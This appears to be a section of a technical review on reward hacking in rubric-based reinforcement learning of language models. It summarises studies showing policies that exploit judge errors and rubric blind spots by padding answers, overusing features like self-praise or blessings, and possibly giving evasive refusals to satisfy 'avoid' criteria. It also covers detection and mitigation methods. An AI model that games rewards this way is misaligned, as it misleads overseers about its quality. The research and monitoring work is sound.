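*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured hacking as training progressed. The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

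They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it at one checkpoint but didn't at the previous one. The exploitation rate is

E = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria for the tenant's email, with weights 3, 3 and 2. If the whole panel rejects one of the criteria with weight 3, the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

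| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine with the weak judge, so a larger policy doesn't prevent the problem.

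The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy exploits no more errors than before. If 100 newly credited criteria include 39 errors and 61 genuine gains, the rate is 39%. If the genuine gains later fall to 21, the rate rises to 39/60, or 65%. The policy's actual quality is therefore a better guide. With the weak judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, although the training score kept rising. The fall erased about a fifth of the policy's gain (Mahmoud and colleagues say 25%). With the strong judge, the score reached 31.6% by step 450.

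The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's unanimous verdicts did (80.2 and 80.5 respectively, on a measure that balances passes and fails). The experts might therefore agree with GPT-OSS-120B in some cases where it and the panel disagree. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because all three panel models have to reject a criterion, but the rates for the strong judge could be too high.

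They had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The examples below apply these to the tenant's email.

| Judge error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an answer that meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | Credits "a complete email that needs only names and dates" when the sum of money is also blank |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Credits "state that the stain was there before the tenant moved in" when the email only says the tenant was careful |
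| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | Credits "give the landlord a date by which to reply" when the email only says "soon" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. MRRG's ban on compound criteria should reduce partial-credit errors. More exact wording, such as "name a calendar date by which the landlord should reply", may help with the other two types.

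### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

The medical run with GPT-OSS-120B gives the most important result for MRRG, because Fu and colleagues used the same judge to train their policies. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the trained policy and the original model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. It also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

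| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A better judge couldn't have prevented this, because the panel also preferred the trained policy when it used the rubrics. The likely cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was on criteria about avoiding faults or being correct. During training, the share of "contain" criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria met fell slightly. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers include more of what the rubrics list, but they also make more claims that can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues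 point out that this evidence is correlational, and they didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance of criteria.

The comparison without rubrics wasn't neutral either. The panel was instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. Two of the five qualities in the prompt, conciseness and relevance, also count against padding. People might have preferred the longer answers more often than the panel did, but no human raters took part. On HealthBench prompts, whose physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on "avoid" criteria, the disagreement was much smaller. The panel preferred the original model in 57% of the comparisons in which both methods produced a winner.

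It is unclear whether roles would improve the balance. In the NASDAQ example, criteria about avoiding faults account for 2 of 19 points (11%) in the single-evaluator rubric and 11 of 25 (44%) in the multi-role one. But in the "huli" example, criteria about accuracy and avoiding faults fall from 5 of 13 points (38%) to 5 of 24 (21%). Calculating these shares for all 2,000 training rubrics would be easy and would show whether MRRG has the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

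An answer can meet "avoid" criteria by committing to very little, so a rubric with many of them can reward evasive answers. For example, a policy trained on the NASDAQ rubric could learn to explain why requests are impractical instead of attempting them. Developers should therefore watch for evasive answers as well as long ones.

MRRG's training run was also much shorter, with 48,000 rollouts. The medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues used about a million (12,519 prompts, five epochs and 16 rollouts per prompt). MRRG's benchmark gains therefore don't show what would happen in a longer run. Fu and colleagues report neither the length of the trained policy's answers nor a rubric-free comparison of the policy with the original model.

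### Repairing the rubric before training

RubricArmor, a method by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looks for blind spots before training and fixes them. It starts with a rubric that a model writes from the prompt alone, then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but has a serious defect, and describes the defect.
2. The judge checks that the answer passes every criterion.
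3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric so that it catches the defect.
5. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer finds the new criteria sound.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a revision. Unlike the MRRG test, it confirms that each attack works, and it uses successful attacks to improve the rubric.

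Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of preference pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Repairs based on described defects, without writing an attack answer | 71.7% |
| Repairs based on answers with no deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| Chasing the Tail, the best baseline | 74.0% |
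| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Ties counted as half correct, and the average rubric barely grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on JudgeBench), so the improvement can't come mainly from longer rubrics breaking more ties. That could still explain part of MRRG's improvement. The table also suggests that asking a model what its rubric lacks isn't enough, and that it helps to have a bad answer that passes the rubric.

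Yang and colleagues also tested RubricArmor as a reward by training three small policies on 2,000 WildChat prompts. It came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with rewards from other generated rubrics. Part of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B came from longer answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, rose by 11.9 points, but by only 4.7 after a correction for length. Qwen2.5-3B gained 8.7 points with or without the correction. These are final scores, so they are only indirect evidence about hacking.

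The paper criticises MRRG for adding viewpoints without testing the rubric against answers that exploit it, but doesn't include MRRG in its experiments. The two methods would combine well, since MRRG's pooled rubric could replace the one written from the prompt alone, and the attacks would then show which blind spots remain. Long rubrics would require many verdicts. If each of seven rounds checks one attack and one revision against 25 criteria, a prompt needs up to 350 verdicts, and 2,000 prompts need up to 700,000. That is more than half the number needed for MRRG's training run. Merging paraphrased criteria first would reduce the number of verdicts.

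The method relies on a quality judge to recognise defects, so it can't repair any that this judge also misses. In the experiments, one model played the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer. A developer could use a different model as the quality judge, or have people check the defects for the most sensitive prompts.

### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but uses only a random part of it at each training step. At a 50% dropout rate, half the criteria don't count towards the reward in that step. All rollouts for a prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The next time the prompt comes up, the method draws a new selection. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore raises the reward only some of the time.

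The effect depends on how many criteria an answer's advantage comes from. Let δₖ be the answer's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict. With the full rubric, the answer's lead over its group, in points, is the sum of wₖδₖ. If the method drops each criterion with probability f, the lead has

mean = (1 − f) × Σ wₖδₖ

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Suppose one answer leads by 3 points because of a single criterion of weight 3, and another leads by 3 points because of three criteria of weight 1, with each δₖ close to 1. At a dropout rate of 50%, both lead by 1.5 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 1.5 for the first and 0.87 for the second. The policy therefore receives a steadier signal from the broader improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition rather than a proven mechanism. The same noise affects legitimate improvements that depend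 on one important criterion, such as asking for the full $900.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded answers to medical prompts from HealthBench-Hard and science prompts from ResearchQA. The table shows Claude's scores.

| Subject and policy size | Best checkpoint, no dropout | Steps 400–600, no dropout | Steps 400–600, 30% dropout | Steps 400–600, 50% dropout |
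|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Without dropout, the 8B medical policy's score from Claude peaked at about step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Dropout slowed such declines but didn't prevent them. In every row, the best checkpoint without dropout scored higher than the later average with it. Choosing the highest of about 30 noisy measurements exaggerates the peak somewhat, but not enough to explain gaps of 10 points or more in science. If a developer has a good independent judge, stopping at the peak works better than continuing with dropout. Dropout is more useful for limiting the damage if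 training runs too long.

The medical gains from dropout could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only the 4B medical runs with 50% dropout, and the second run scored 23.1, compared with 26.2 for the first and 23.2 without dropout. The science gains of up to 7 points are more convincing. In the 8B medical runs, dropout rates from 20% to 50% all scored at least slightly higher than no dropout, while 60% scored lower.

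MRRG also keeps paraphrases, which makes dropout less effective. If three roles word the same requirement differently, 50% dropout removes all three criteria only about 12.5% of the time, so the policy usually still earns points for the same trick. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears about half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. The 2.8 comes from the 4B medical policy and compares only the later of each method's two runs. Averaging both runs reduces the difference to about 0.9.

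Dropout would also save MRRG money. In these experiments, one judge call covered all the criteria, so dropping some didn't change the cost. MRRG makes a separate call for each criterion, so a 50% dropout rate would cut the 1.2 million verdicts to about 600,000. A developer should exempt gates and safety criteria, because dropping them half the time could teach the policy that a dangerous dose is sometimes acceptable.

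### Finding the step at which hacking starts

Stopping at the peak requires a signal that quality has begun to fall. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) builds a test environment in which the exploit is known. It adds a 0.5 bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer has a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. Hacking starts when the bonus makes up a large enough part of the reward and the feature becomes common among high-scoring answers.

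When Qwen3-4B was trained with each of the four features on two datasets, hacking occurred in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The policy usually discovered a feature sooner if good answers tended to have it early in training. On HealthBench, hacking began at step 68 for blessings, which were about equally common in good and bad answers, and at step 460 for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. For MRRG, this suggests that caveats, tidy headings and other features that often accompany good answers could be among the first that a policy learns to overuse.

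Wang and colleagues also built an agent that uses the training log to find when reward hacking begins. It receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, identifies a feature the policy is likely exploiting, measures how common that feature is and then narrows down the step at which it rose sharply. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. A general coding agent with the same data was off by 33 steps at best. Two monitors that looked at each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

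Real hacking is probably harder to find, because each test run had one planted feature that is easy to describe. A policy that gradually writes longer answers with more mistakes has no single feature like that. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no other model, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy answers prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

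Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had read the rubric. A gap of −0.3 means each token is typically about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it.

In all four training runs, this measure had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the measure stopped improving midway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising until about the end.

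This signal can reveal judge errors but not blind spots in the rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving until the end, so anyone relying on the signal would have continued training. But when the panel judged without the rubrics, it preferred the original model to the policy from that run.

### A monitoring routine

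No single measurement detects both kinds of hacking, so a developer using MRRG should track several. A practical plan is to set aside about 200 prompts and test the policy on them at ten or more checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a strong model from a different family than the training judge should score the answers with the pooled rubric. It should also compare them with the original model's answers without any rubric, seeing each pair in both orders.

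| Training judge's score | Independent judge's score with the rubric | Comparison without a rubric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Prefers the trained policy | Real improvement |
| Rises | Levels off or falls | Either result | Judge errors |
| Rises | Rises | Prefers the original model | A blind spot, or a bias in the comparison |

If judge errors are the problem, the developer should return to the checkpoint with the best independent score and use a better judge or clearer criteria. If the rubric has a blind spot, it needs new criteria, and the explanations from the comparison are a good place to look for them.

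This is affordable if the independent judge checks the whole rubric in one call. Mahmoud and colleagues found that using a separate call for each criterion changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points. Ten checkpoints would then need 2,000 calls for the rubric scores and 4,000 for the comparisons, far fewer than the training judge's 1.2 million, although each call would be longer and more expensive.

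Average answer length is easy to record. Longer answers aren't necessarily worse, but a policy whose answers have nearly tripled in length, as in the medical run, needs a closer look. Checking whether it still wins comparisons against answers of similar length would help separate better content from padding. A sudden drop in length, or a rise in refusals and caveats, may mean the policy is exploiting "avoid" criteria.

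MRRG also lets the developer monitor each role separately. Suppose the domain expert's score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 according to the training judge but only to 0.45 according to the independent one, while the two judges agree about the linguist's score. The policy has probably learned to sound accurate, and the expert's criteria need a better judge or more specific wording. The pooled score could hide this because real gains in style would make the judges' overall disagreement look small.

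Finally, people should read some answers without seeing the rubric, since the independent judge may share the generator's blind spots. Fifty pairs would be enough to detect a preference as strong as the panel's 78% preference for the original model, because chance alone would rarely produce a result above 64%. Detecting smaller declines would take several hundred pairs, so a developer with a limited budget should save most human ratings for the checkpoint it is about to release.
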